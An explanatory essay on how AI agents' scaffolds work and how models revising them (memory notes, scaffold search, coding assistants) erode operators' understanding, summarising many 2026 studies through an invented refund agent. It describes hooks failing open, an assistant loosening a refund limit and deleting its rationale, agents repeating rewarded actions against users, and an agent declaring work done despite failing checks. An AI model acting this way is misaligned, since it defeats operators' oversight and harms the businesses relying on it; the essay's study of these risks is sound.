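# Loss of human understanding when AI designs and revises its own scaffolding

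## What is an agent's scaffold, and what does it mean to understand one?

A large language model takes in text and returns text. To open a file, send an email or refund a customer, it needs software that gathers its input, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and stores the results. The model and this software together make up an AI agent. The software, including its instructions, notes and settings, is the agent's scaffold, which many engineers call the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, treats the two words as near-synonyms and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the scaffold determines what input the model receives, which tools it may call, where the agent keeps its records, how it recovers from failures and when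 it may stop.

The smallest scaffold that Barbaste and colleagues examined, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of Python: a loop, one prompt template, one tool that runs commands, a list of messages, and limits on cost and steps. The largest have about a million lines. Mini-SWE-agent's reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, are still in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, though the comparison is rough because the systems use different models. Much of the extra code in larger scaffolds handles safety, error recovery, cost control and ways of extending the agent. The operator, meaning the person or organisation that configures and runs the agent, has good reason to keep track of these functions.

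Operators once wrote nearly all of their agents' instructions themselves or took them from a vendor, but models now write some of them. Agents save notes for their own later sessions and draft instruction files on request. In automated scaffold search, a model repeatedly rewrites a scaffold and keeps the versions that score best. A self-revision is any change that a model writes to a scaffold, whether that model is the agent itself or another one. After enough self-revisions, an operator can be running an agent on instructions that no person wrote and perhaps no person has read.

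### One step of an agent's work

An invented online shop uses an agent to answer customers who ask for refunds. The staff have written a one-page refund policy. Customers get a full refund if their parcel never arrives or if they return unused goods within 30 days. A parcel that the customer signed for does not count as lost, and a member of staff must approve any refund above $100. The agent has one tool for looking up orders and another for sending refunds, and it keeps notes from past conversations. A hook, which is code that runs automatically at a fixed point in an agent's work, blocks every refund above $100.

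When a customer writes that a $40 kettle never came, the scaffold includes the message in a much longer text that it sends to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what this text contains for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. General instructions and definitions of the available tools come first, followed by a description of what the agent may do on the machine, the operator's own instructions from several sources, the current folder, and finally the user's request. For the refund agent, the text would contain general instructions on dealing with customers, definitions of the two tools, the shop's policy, the notes from memory, and finally the complaint about the kettle.

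The model returns either a message for the customer or a request to use a tool. Here it requests an order lookup. The model doesn't run tools itself, so the scaffold runs the lookup, appends the result (the carrier lost the parcel) and sends the whole text back to the model. The model then requests a $40 refund. Before the refund tool runs, the hook receives the tool's name and the amount, compares the amount with the $100 limit and allows the call. The tool issues the refund, the scaffold appends the confirmation, and the model returns an apology. The loop ends because this output contains no tool request. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for the company's coding agent, Claude Code, using a repair job that takes four rounds: running the failing tests, reading the files, fixing the code and testing again, and reporting.

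Afterwards, the scaffold keeps a record of the session. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine. The agent may also add a note to its memory. A new session starts without the old conversation, so the transcript stays on disk unless someone resumes that conversation. But the scaffold loads memory notes into new sessions, where they can affect what happens to the next customer.

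### The parts of a scaffold

The names of the parts vary a little between products. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight ways to configure five popular coding agents. Only context files and skills existed in all five. The table lists the parts that matter most here.

| Part | What it is | In the refund agent | How it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
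| System prompt | Instructions that the scaffold sends ahead of every conversation | General conduct towards customers | The model reads it |
| Context file | A text file of standing instructions, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the agent loads at the start of each session | The refund policy | The model reads it |
| Skill | Packaged instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads when a task calls for them | A procedure for parcels stuck in customs | The model reads the text; scripts run as code |
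| Tool description | Text about what a tool does and which inputs it takes | Two sentences on the refund tool | The model reads it; separate code does the work |
| Memory | Notes that the agent writes in one session and reads in later ones | Notes on how past complaints ended | The model reads it |
| Hook | Code that runs automatically at a fixed point | The $100 block | Code enforces it |
| Control code | The program that runs the loop, assembles the text, executes tools and applies permissions and limits | The loop, with a cap on steps per customer | Code enforces it |

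A tool belongs to both categories in the last column. Its code determines what it can do, but the model selects a tool using only its name, description and list of inputs. Nothing ensures that these match one another or the code. One of the example definitions in Bolin pairs the name "get-forecast" with a description about weather alerts.

### What code enforces and what the model only reads

Advisory parts of a scaffold work only by influencing the model. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* says that Claude Code treats context files and memory notes as context, not enforced configuration. Anthropic does not guarantee that the model will follow them strictly, and if two rules conflict, the model may follow either one. Claude Code does enforce permission settings, whatever the model outputs. If the shop's $100 rule existed only in the policy file, a persuasive customer might talk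 the agent into breaking it. With a working hook, the refund tool rejects the $150 request regardless of what the customer says.

Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, divides the controls on an agent into four layers: instructions, permission rules, sandboxing (which confines commands to a limited part of the machine) and isolation by the operating system. Only the instructions are advisory. Soldani calls confusion between the layers the most common cause of loss of control over agents, though this is a practitioner's judgement and not based on a count of incidents. The layers are easy to confuse, and even the first version of the handbook contradicted itself on whether code enforced two of them or three.

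Most developers seem to rely on advisory mechanisms. Among 2,853 software repositories with some agent configuration, Galster and colleagues found that context files were the most common mechanism and often the only one. Hooks and most other mechanisms each appeared in fewer than 20% of repositories for every tool with enough repositories to judge. The study counted only files inside repositories, so it would have missed permission rules that a company sets centrally or a developer keeps on their own machine. By contrast, Barbaste and colleagues found that agent vendors moved behavioural rules from prompt text into configuration between April and July 2026.

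Enforcing a rule in code means that the code runs regardless of what the model returns, but the code may still not do what the operator wants. A hook in Claude Code blocks an action by ending with exit code 2. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, most other error codes let the action go ahead unless the operator has set the hook to block on failure. So if someone renamed the field that holds the refund amount and the shop's hook crashed as a result, a $500 refund could pass with only an error notice in the transcript. A hook also covers only the actions that the operator attached it to. According to the same guide, a hook on the file-editing tools misses files that the agent changes through shell commands. The shop's hook would likewise miss a new tool for issuing store credit. Some hooks use a second model to make the decision, and in those cases the code guarantees that a check takes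 place but not what the verdict will be.

### Three kinds of understanding

Understanding a scaffold includes knowing which parts are currently in use, what each part does, and why it is there. An operator may know some of these things but not others.

Knowing what is in force means being able to list the text, code and settings that act on the agent now. Opening the policy file is not enough, because Claude Code joins instruction files from several folders, loads others only when the agent reaches the folder they belong to, and gives the model a short description of each skill but the full text only on use. It also inserts messages of its own, and Anthropic tells users that if the agent follows a rule they never wrote, such as adding a co-author line to a saved change, the rule may have come from one of these. A software update can change the list too. According to Anthropic's glossary,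 Claude Code can read a repository's AGENTS.md directly only from version 2.1.277 on, so a file that had no effect before the update may take effect after it. Operators can use one command to list the instruction files in the current session, and a hook to log each file as it loads. But when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version that includes an encrypted item, which preserves what the model had taken from the conversation in a form the user cannot read.

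Knowing what each part does means being able to predict how the agent's behaviour would change if the part were changed or removed. Reading and testing code helps a lot with this, but code can still behave unexpectedly. The shop's hook checks one refund at a time, so two $60 refunds on a single $120 order both pass unless the hook also keeps a running total. The effect of advisory text is much harder to predict because it depends on the model and on everything else in the prompt. The direct method is ablation, which means removing the part, running the agent on the same tasks and measuring the difference.

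Knowing why a part of a scaffold is there means knowing the reason for it, the evidence behind it and who would have to agree to its removal. Scaffolds record this poorly. Anthropic advises users to add a rule to the context file when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, but the file may not record the mistake itself. Maintainers can give their reasons in comments, but Claude Code saves space by stripping these out before it passes the file to the model. A model that drafts a new rule from the loaded text alone therefore does not see the reasons for the old ones. Claude Code also deletes old transcripts, after thirty days by default as Soldani notes, but keeps memory notes until someone edits or deletes them, so a note can outlast the only record of the conversation that led to it.

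### Three small edits to the refund agent

Suppose that after a month the agent saves a memory note saying that customers with missing parcels are satisfied when they get a full refund straight away. The note summarizes the month accurately but doesn't mention signatures, and in later sessions the agent begins to refund people who signed for their parcels and now say they cannot find them. The policy file has not changed, so a manager who reads it will be wrong about which refund rules are in force. The actual configuration now differs from the approved one, which engineers call configuration drift.

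*MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks from agents' memories, lists almost exactly this error among its customer-service failures. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested the underlying weakness in seven leading models of the time, using 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Each case combined a history of past actions and feedback with a new request. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the business. In one of the paper's illustrations, a service agent offers refunds nobody has asked for. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the figure measures how strongly a misleading memory can steer a model, not how often agents write one, though simulations of whole conversations gave similar results.

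Suppose a proposer, a model that reads an agent's past runs and writes the next version of its scaffold, finds cases where the agent hesitated over valid claims. The refund tool's description used to read "Refunds an order. Use only when the policy entitles the customer to a refund." The proposer changes the second sentence to "Use to resolve a complaint about an order." It logs the change and the reason, and a manager reads both. The manager now knows what the description says and why it changed, but no longer knows how it affects the agent's behaviour. The policy is still in the prompt, so whether the agent will refund someone who just dislikes the colour of a kettle depends on how much the policy and the new description each influence the model. To find out, the shop would have to run both versions on the same set of complaints.

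The last edit changes the hook that limits refunds. A comment in the original code recorded that the finance director had set the $100 limit after a run of fraudulent claims. A member of staff asks a coding assistant to reduce complaints about delay, and the assistant rewrites the hook so that customers with more than five past orders can receive up to $200. It also deletes the comment while tidying the file. Anyone can see that the hook is in force and use a few trial orders to check which refunds it allows. But nobody at the shop can explain why the threshold is five orders, or whether the exemption took the fraud into account. Once the finance director has left, nobody can explain the original $100 limit either, so a manager who wants to change the rule won't know the reasons behind it.

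With all three edits in place, the agent can pay $180 to a regular customer for a parcel that the customer signed for. The written policy, which has not changed, forbids that payment on two grounds.

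## How do models come to write and revise their own scaffolds?

Models write scaffolds mainly as part of an agent's own work, through an automated search, or in response to a request to a coding assistant. The shop's three edits came about in these ways, which differ in how much of a change a person sees before it takes effect.

The model itself stays the same in all of these cases. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate methods that update a model's parameters from methods that update its scaffold, and they describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse. To reverse a change, an operator must still know that it happened and whether later changes depend on it.

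### What people see of the changes

Engineers still write most scaffolds (Xu 2026, *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*), but many now describe the change they want and let a coding agent produce it. Anthropic's engineers, for example, use Claude Code to develop Claude Code. A person starts each of these changes, and the engineer sees the request, the code diff and the test results and can reject the change. The reasons for the details are harder to find because the model chose many of them, such as the shop's threshold of five orders, which nobody had asked for.

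An agent can change its own scaffold during use without anyone asking it to. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, let agents do this while playing unfamiliar games. In one set of games, the agent could call tools at any point to read and write its own skills. Some agents wrote new exploration tools, such as "frame_diff" and "route_markers". In another set, where each run lasted twelve hours, a second agent on the same model reviewed the scaffold after three submissions or 120 minutes, whichever came first, and could revise it or leave it unchanged. People can follow such changes by reading the current files and the transcript, but unless the operator requires approval, a change takes effect before anyone has looked at it.

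In an automated search, people mainly choose the tasks, the scoring rule and the starting scaffold, then receive a finished program with its scores at the end. The search may also keep every intermediate version and the proposer's stated reasons. This record is much fuller than a memory note, but few people will have time to read it all.

### From proofs to test scores

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is older than language models. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from the early 1980s, represented its rules of thumb as code that it could modify and test. According to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change raised its expected utility.

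Systems built on language models relied on test scores, rather than proof, to judge revisions. The Self-Taught Optimizer of Zelikman and colleagues, from 2023, used a language model to improve a program that improved other programs, then applied that program to itself. In ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), by Hu, Lu and Clune, one agent programmed new agents and built on its earlier discoveries. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 let coding agents rewrite their own code. It kept many versions and favoured the higher-scoring ones when choosing which to develop further.

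In 2026 researchers turned to revising the whole scaffold. Xu compares twelve earlier and concurrent methods, and in eight of them the proposer runs on a different scaffold from the one it edits, so the system doing the rewriting stays fixed while the scaffold it edits changes. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) lets part of the rewriting system change too. A single unchanging model performs the tasks, rewrites the task scaffold, and rewrites the code that decides how to generate and select new versions. Of the code, only the outermost program stays fixed. Before each round the model has to write down which earlier version it will start from and why, what it expects to improve, and what result would count against the idea.

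### Meta-Harness step by step

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, describe a search that many later researchers have built on or compared themselves with. They hold a model M fixed and look for the scaffold H that gives it the highest expected score:

H* = arg max over H of E[ r(τ, x) ]

Here x is a task, τ is the complete record of one run of M inside H on that task, and r is the run's score. E is the average over tasks and over random variation between runs. For the refund agent, x would be a customer's complaint, and r might be 1 if the outcome matched the shop's policy and 0 otherwise. When cost also matters, the search keeps each scaffold that no other candidate beats on both score and cost. The formula has no term for whether a person can follow the scaffold, so any readability is a by-product.

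The search starts from a few existing scaffolds. It runs each one on a set of search tasks and saves its code, scores and full execution traces (prompts, tool calls and model outputs) in a separate folder. The proposer, here Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, looks through the folders with ordinary search commands, considers why earlier versions may have failed and writes new ones. An automatic check rejects candidates that do not fit the required interface. The search runs the rest on the search tasks, saves their results in new folders and starts another round. A typical search evaluates about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. The researchers then test the best candidates, usually on tasks not used in the search.

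During a ten-round search on TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of 89 hard command-line tasks, the proposer opened a median of 82 files per round. About 41% of these files were source code from earlier scaffolds, and 40% were execution traces. A single evaluation can produce up to ten million tokens of such material.

Lee and colleagues tested which of this information mattered by withholding parts of it during a search on text classification. With only the code and scores of earlier versions, the proposer's median candidate reached 34.6% accuracy. Adding model-written summaries of the runs raised the median only to 34.9%. With the raw traces, it reached 50.0%. The summaries evidently left out details the proposer needed to diagnose failures. Managers who follow a search through summaries may be missing the same details, although the experiment involved no human readers.

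The proposer's notes from the TerminalBench-2 search are clear enough to follow. Its first two candidates each combined a code repair with a new prompt that told the agent to clean up after itself. They scored 5.6 and 6.7 points below the starting scaffold's 64.4%. In the third round, the proposer attributed the drop to the prompt, so it restored the old one and kept the repairs. This version scored only 1.1 points below the starting scaffold, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. After six failures in a row, the proposer left the existing logic alone and added a step that lists the machine's files, programming languages and memory before the agent's first move. This candidate was the best of the run and added only about 80 lines of code. A reader can learn from the notes why that step exists, but the notes are best treated as hypotheses, because most were tested only by the next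 candidate's score.

On text classification, the scaffold selected from the search reached 48.6% on held-out test data, against 40.9% for the best human-designed scaffold, while adding less than a quarter as much context. A scaffold for retrieving worked examples raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models. On TerminalBench-2 with Opus 4.6, the new scaffold scored 76.4%, against 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the human-written scaffolds that the search started from. This small lead is less convincing because Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks. They checked the code for task-specific text, but part of the lead may still come from fitting those tasks.

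### An agent that edits the code it runs on

The proposer in Meta-Harness never works inside the scaffolds it writes. In Xu's system, by contrast, a frozen model first solves a batch of tasks inside a scaffold. Then, in a fresh session inside the same version of that scaffold, the same model reads the records and edits the scaffold's code. Each edit therefore changes how the model will work on the next one.

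Xu started from a 49-line Python file containing a system prompt of a few sentences, one tool for running commands, and a basic loop. It did not limit the length of a command's output or how long a command could run, and it could not shorten a conversation that grew too long. In each of five rounds, the model attempted 60 new tasks, twelve from each of five benchmarks. The benchmarks covered command-line engineering, simulated phone apps, questions about old Treasury documents, customer service at a bank, and repairs to real software. As proposer, the model then received the current code, the complete records of all 60 runs, the graders' output and, after the first round, the record of its previous editing session. It could change any file in the scaffold, but not the small outer program that calls the model, executes commands and records the runs.

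The acceptance rule was lenient. A new version replaced the old one if it changed only the scaffold, included at least one change besides edits to the notes, stayed within a limit on new lines and completed a trial run with a stand-in for the model. The rule did not compare the new version's score with the old one's. As Xu acknowledges, whether an edit helped depended almost entirely on the model's judgement.

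The proposer kept evolution notes, a file passed from round to round with the code, in which it recorded which edits had worked, which earlier judgements were wrong and what to try next. An edit budget limited how many lines it could add per round, from 500 in the first round down to 100 in the fifth. Deletions and changes to the notes did not count. Xu introduced the budget after exploratory runs in which the scaffold collected rules that held only for single tasks and the proposer was still making large edits near the end. In one of those runs, the scaffold grew from 49 lines to 1,210 in five rounds. The budget may not explain the whole difference between the exploratory runs and the main experiment. The exploratory runs also used a higher reasoning setting, and in the main experiment OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never came close to the cap, adding 262 lines in the first round when it could have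 added 500.

GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold grew to 430 lines over the five rounds. In the first round, the model added limits on output and running time, a way of shortening long conversations, and a tool for viewing images. In the third, it added an independent review, which clears the conversation and then has the model check its result. Two further rounds on a new benchmark brought the total to 524 lines. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on tasks that Xu held back from the five original benchmarks.

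| Model | 49-line seed | Scaffold built by engineers | After five rounds | Change from seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.75 | 58.88 (Claude Code) | 59.01 | +5.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.69 | 59.56 (Codex) | 60.64 | +4.95 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.18 | 54.33 (Claude Code) | 55.12 | +1.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.47 | 54.77 (Codex) | 37.24 | −9.23 |

Chance could easily explain the gain for GLM-5.3-Flash, but not the gains of about 5 points for GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The differences between the first three models' own scaffolds and the commercial ones are too small to show which is better. On five benchmarks that the first five rounds had not used, GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold again matched Codex, at 70.93 against 71.23, and beat the seed by 12.47 points. Most of that lead came from one benchmark, where very long search results had repeatedly crashed the seed.

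Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement came from runs that had previously crashed or run out of time. The share of runs that ended in a wrong answer did not fall. The model had mostly made its scaffold run more reliably, which commercial scaffolds already did well. GLM-5.3 is an exception, since more than half of its gain came from tasks it had previously answered wrongly.

GPT-5.6 Luna, the weaker of the two OpenAI models, damaged its own scaffold. The scaffold's method for shortening conversations could delete everything except the system prompt and the task description, and in interactive tasks it deleted the user's request. The agent then inspected its surroundings repeatedly until time ran out. When Luna read the records as proposer, it took the long runs for useless repetition and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over three rounds. Each version ran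 without crashing, so it passed the acceptance rule.

The stronger model also made a harmful mistake, and recorded its reasoning in its notes. In the last round, GPT-5.6 Sol found a failed task in which the agent had asked the user a question, received no reply and placed an order anyway. According to the messaging tool's description, a successful call ends the agent's turn. The proposer concluded that the scaffold had not followed this, and added a rule that ends the task once the agent has sent a message. But some tasks in the phone-app benchmark require more work after a message. The agent had solved eight of 20 such held-out tasks before the edit, and solved none after it. An operator who read the notes would have known about the rule and the reason for it, but could still have failed to foresee its effect.

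The code is short enough for one programmer to read in full, but a programmer who reads the scaffold from one run learns only a limited amount about what the next run will produce. Xu ran the first five rounds three times with GPT-5.6 Sol. The three scaffolds were 430, 562 and 621 lines long and scored within a point of one another, but they shortened conversations differently and only one kept the independent review. Two of the runs cost over $600 each and the other about $200, because two of the scaffolds kept rewriting earlier parts of the conversation and so lost the provider's discount on repeated text. The proposer's instructions had not mentioned cost, and the benchmark scores did not reflect the difference.

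### Does self-revision pay?

Whether operators should accept instructions they did not write depends partly on how much those instructions help. The least favourable evidence concerns skills that a model writes before it has tried the task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks from areas such as finance, science and office work. It compared agents that had no skills with agents that had skills selected and reviewed by people, and with agents that had skills the same model had just written. The model wrote its skills in a separate session, in which it was given the task description and Anthropic's skill for writing skills, and was told not to solve the task.

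All three tested agents did worse with self-written skills than with no skills. The pass rate fell by 8.1 points for Claude Code with Opus 4.7, 11.3 for Codex with GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The curated skills raised it by 18.2, 19.7 and 24.8 points respectively, so the format works, at least when the content is good.

Li and colleagues then examined a small number of runs with unusually large gaps. In ten of twelve runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, read or mentioned the new skills. With Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes used up effort that the task needed. Other failures came from skills that the agent did follow. One skill gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres and included a script to convert them, so the agent reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption.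 The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test for this task to accept the millimetre reading too. In the clearest success for a self-written skill, the model had listed the specific items that the test would check, so the skill was of little use for any other task.

These agents wrote their skills without any feedback, so the results don't measure how well agents learn from experience. Wang and colleagues tested whether revising a scaffold with feedback works better than simply trying again. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected edition of the command-line benchmark, allowed each method five rounds or attempts, and averaged the results over three models. When the agents had no access to the tests, a single attempt with the original scaffold succeeded 68.2% of the time. The success rate rose to 72.3% when the model made five independent attempts and chose the best, but was 67.4%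 when it revised the scaffold across tasks. When the tests were available to guide the work and select answers, the five attempts reached 82.0% and the revised scaffold 69.7%.

Retrying takes extra compute on every task, whereas a scaffold improved once could in principle save more compute over thousands of later tasks than the search used. So Wang and colleagues also searched for a better scaffold on 45 tasks, chose the best version using 10 others, and tested it on 34 new ones. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the search.

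That seems to conflict with Xu's study, where GPT-5.6 Sol gained 18 points on held-out tasks from the same benchmark. The starting scaffolds may partly explain the difference. Xu's scored 66.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol, while Wang and colleagues' scored 72.1% with the older GPT-5.4, although on a different selection of tasks. Xu's starting scaffold was probably holding its model back, and removing obvious faults is easier than improving a scaffold that already works. Xu also did not test whether spending the same money on retries with the starting scaffold would have done as well.

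Wang and colleagues got a different result with games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must discover, agents using Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when they could revise their memory, skills, tools and hooks during play, and 43.3 when they kept a fixed scaffold and refined their play. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. The improvement was smaller on a group of long strategy and simulation games, from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. These games give detailed feedback throughout and leave plenty of room for improvement. Zhou's results fit this pattern, with scores rising by 15 to 39 points on text games of moderate difficulty but not at all on one that was beyond the model's ability.

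However, Wang and colleagues revised the scaffold for one game at a time and did not examine whether the result would help with another. The refund agent gets only one attempt at each complaint. It can't send several refunds and keep the best, so the shop can't use the simplest form of the retries that worked best on Terminal-Bench. The agent also may not learn for weeks whether a decision was right, so it lacks the steady feedback that helped in the games.

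Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, asked whether a better score means that a new scaffold lets the agent solve tasks it couldn't solve before, or only that the agent succeeds more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve. They used Meta-Harness to optimize scaffolds and ran each task up to 128 times. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n recorded runs on a task succeeded, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They average this over all tasks.

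On LawBench, where the model must name the criminal charges that fit a case, the optimized scaffold helped a small model beat a much larger one with a basic scaffold by 16.05 points on a single attempt. With 64 attempts, the small model was 4 points behind. Most of its improvement over its own earlier performance came from more reliably answering cases it could already sometimes solve. Of the 53 cases it had solved at least once before, it still solved 49, and it solved seven new ones. This reliability is useful to people whose agent gets only one attempt, but less so to researchers who hope that agents will keep improving by solving problems they could not solve before.

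The model did gain new abilities when the scaffold changed what information it could find. HotpotQA is a benchmark whose questions require facts from several articles. On one question about a film, the original scaffold repeated the question in its second search and never found the article it needed in 128 attempts. The optimized scaffold searched for the name it had just found and answered correctly 122 times. However, one search for better scaffolds produced 40 candidates, and none did as well on the benchmark's hard questions as a larger model with the basic scaffold.

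Kim and colleagues also tested the text-classification scaffold on three datasets that the search had not used. With 64 attempts, it scored 6 to 11 points below the basic scaffold on all three. It had led slightly on two of them with one attempt, but those leads disappeared at the second. By reading the code, the researchers traced one failure to a rule that chose a prompt according to the number and average length of the possible labels. The rule suited legal cases, which can involve several charges. It chose the same prompt for banking enquiries, which each have exactly one correct label, and the model sometimes gave two. This fault appeared only on the new data, even though the rule was visible in the code.

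Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* that models' ability to write useful scaffold updates varies surprisingly little with their general strength. Updates by Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, brought gains close to those from updates by Claude Opus 4.6. Models differed more in how much they benefited from updates. Weak models gained little, and mid-strength models gained the most.

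Luna's failure seems to contradict the finding about writing ability. In Xu's design the same model writes the updates and works under them, so the scores cannot fully separate the two abilities, but according to the records, Luna's losses came from bad edits. Luna may have done badly because Xu let the model rewrite nearly all of the control code and accepted any version that ran, so a single misreading could do serious damage. If small, cheap models can usually write updates as useful as those of the best models, cost will do little to limit how often scaffolds change. Operators will also learn little about an edit from the reputation of the model that wrote it, and will have to test the edit on tasks that model has not seen.

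## Can people tell from the text how an agent will behave?

If people could predict an agent's behaviour by reading its scaffold, they could skip much of this testing. They have some reason to hope for this, because a scaffold edit appears as added and deleted lines, whereas retraining a model changes billions of numbers in ways nobody can read. An engineer at the refund shop can compare yesterday's policy, tool descriptions and hook with today's, see every difference and restore the old files within minutes. The more an agent improves through its scaffold instead of its weights, the more of that improvement people can inspect.

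In 2023, when most agents built on language models barely worked, several AI safety researchers argued that AI at any given level of ability would be safer the more it relied on scaffolding. Agents at the time broke a task into steps that a person could understand and passed text between the steps, so people could check each step and intervene. A better scaffold would also let developers reach the same ability with a weaker model and less end-to-end training, which rewards only the final result and may teach a model methods that nobody sees. Critics replied that the steps would not stay readable, because developers would train agents end to end on long tasks.

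The argument depended partly on people writing the scaffolds, as they did in 2023. Part of it was that interfaces designed by people are preferable to those produced by an optimisation process, such as an automated scaffold search. The rest of the argument still applies, because people can read a scaffold's text even if an AI wrote it.

Builders of self-revising systems make the same point. Lee and colleagues argue that when a search fits its scaffold too closely to the search tasks, people can see the fault by inspecting the code, which they cannot do with weights. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes a supporting case, in which a model that could rewrite a whole coding scaffold without restrictions raised accuracy on held-out tasks to 42.5%. The researchers found the main reason in the new code, which raised the limit on the agent's turns from 12 to 28. Anyone who knew what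 the limit was for could have predicted that the agent would solve more tasks and cost more to run.

*Self-Harness* (2026) pairs edits with runs that help explain them. In one failed run, the model GLM-5 tries to build a graphics program, uses much of its budget on long downloads, and declares the job finished even though its own checks keep failing. With the edited scaffold, it works in short stages and fixes the failed check before it finishes. A reader can see the purpose of the edit and one case where it seems to have worked. The builders chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the edit helps.

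The scaffold, the part of an agent that people can read, also strongly affects what the agent achieves. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) tested models that operate software through its graphical interface, running each one in 126 scaffold configurations with the model and its settings unchanged. GLM 5.3 Flash averaged 10.91 out of 100 in its worst configuration and 90.71 in its best, a difference due only to the scaffold and chance.

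Reading an agent's scaffold is less useful for predicting its behavior when the weights change too. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a system that trains a model and edits its scaffold together, so comparing the scaffold files of two versions shows only part of what changed.

### How readable the files are

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, scored 2,303 context files from 1,925 software repositories with the Flesch Reading Ease formula:

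FRE = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Long sentences and long words lower the score, and a text that scores between 30 and 50 counts as difficult. The median was 42.4 for Claude Code's files, 44.4 for GitHub Copilot's and 51.4 for Codex's.

These scores are a poor guide to whether a person can follow a file. An inspector labelled 100 files as easy, normal or hard without seeing the scores, and the labels correlated with the scores at only 0.19, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The formula treats commands as short words, so it rated files made of clipped bullet points as easy. It rated files that described a project's architecture in full sentences as hard, although a reader could often learn more from them.

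Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, looked for faults in the content of skills. They collected writing advice from 29 online sources, kept each recommendation supported by most of the sources that discussed it, and used these recommendations to list 26 faults, such as an unclear name, a missing example or a missing step for checking the result. Of 238 popular skills from a public marketplace, 237 had at least one fault, and the average was 10.5. A language model detected most of the faults. Its verdicts matched the researchers' labels moderately well, with an F1 score of 0.78 out of 1.

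The figure of over 99% is less serious than it sounds, because 20 of the 26 faults are omissions, and a short skill that works well can still have many of them. The most common fault, found in 94% of the skills, was a lack of guidance to stop the agent from skipping required steps. Hong and colleagues leave open whether any single fault changes what an agent does. They also count a rigid sequence of commands as a fault, which they found in 62% of the skills. Yet agents seem to respond most reliably to rules that name an exact command.

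### From wording to behaviour

The evidence about exact commands comes from *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared the first and last versions of 2,608 skills that maintainers had revised, and picked out new rules that named a specific command, file or identifier. For each rule, a language model wrote a request that needed the rule but did not mention it. For example, one skill for organising notes had gained an instruction to read a project index, and the matching request asked the agent to save a note in the correct project folder. The researchers then gave models each request with the old skill and with the new one, and checked whether the answer contained the required command, file or identifier.

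Across 300 such requests, 16 open models complied 25% of the time on average with the old skills and 66% with the new ones. Every model improved, by 34 to 45 points. This is good evidence for the optimistic case, because someone who reads a concrete new rule can predict in which direction it will change the agent's behavior, even without knowing much about the model.

Predicting the size of the effect is harder. Adding a rule raised compliance by 51 to 66 points, depending on the model, if the old skill had never mentioned the rule's command or file, but by only about 8 points if it had. Revisions that changed only prose or examples shifted compliance with the existing rules by less than 2 points. Some effects would surprise a careful editor. Deleting a duplicate rule lowered compliance by 12 points, though this figure rests on 27 cases. Six models also used a new rule's command or file 2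 to 6 points more often on requests unrelated to the rule.

The effect varied more between models when agents carried out 80 tasks in a sandbox. With the new skills, Devstral Small, a model trained for coding, took the required action in 80% of runs, up from 44%, while Qwen 3.5-9B rose only from 42% to 58%. When the agents had to decide whether to open the skill, as they do in commercial tools, they lost about half of the gain on average, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept all of its gain. Human judges, who did not know which version of the skill an agent had used, rated the finished work of three agents correct only about 10 percentage points more often with the new version, so an agent can evidently follow a new rule and still get the task wrong.

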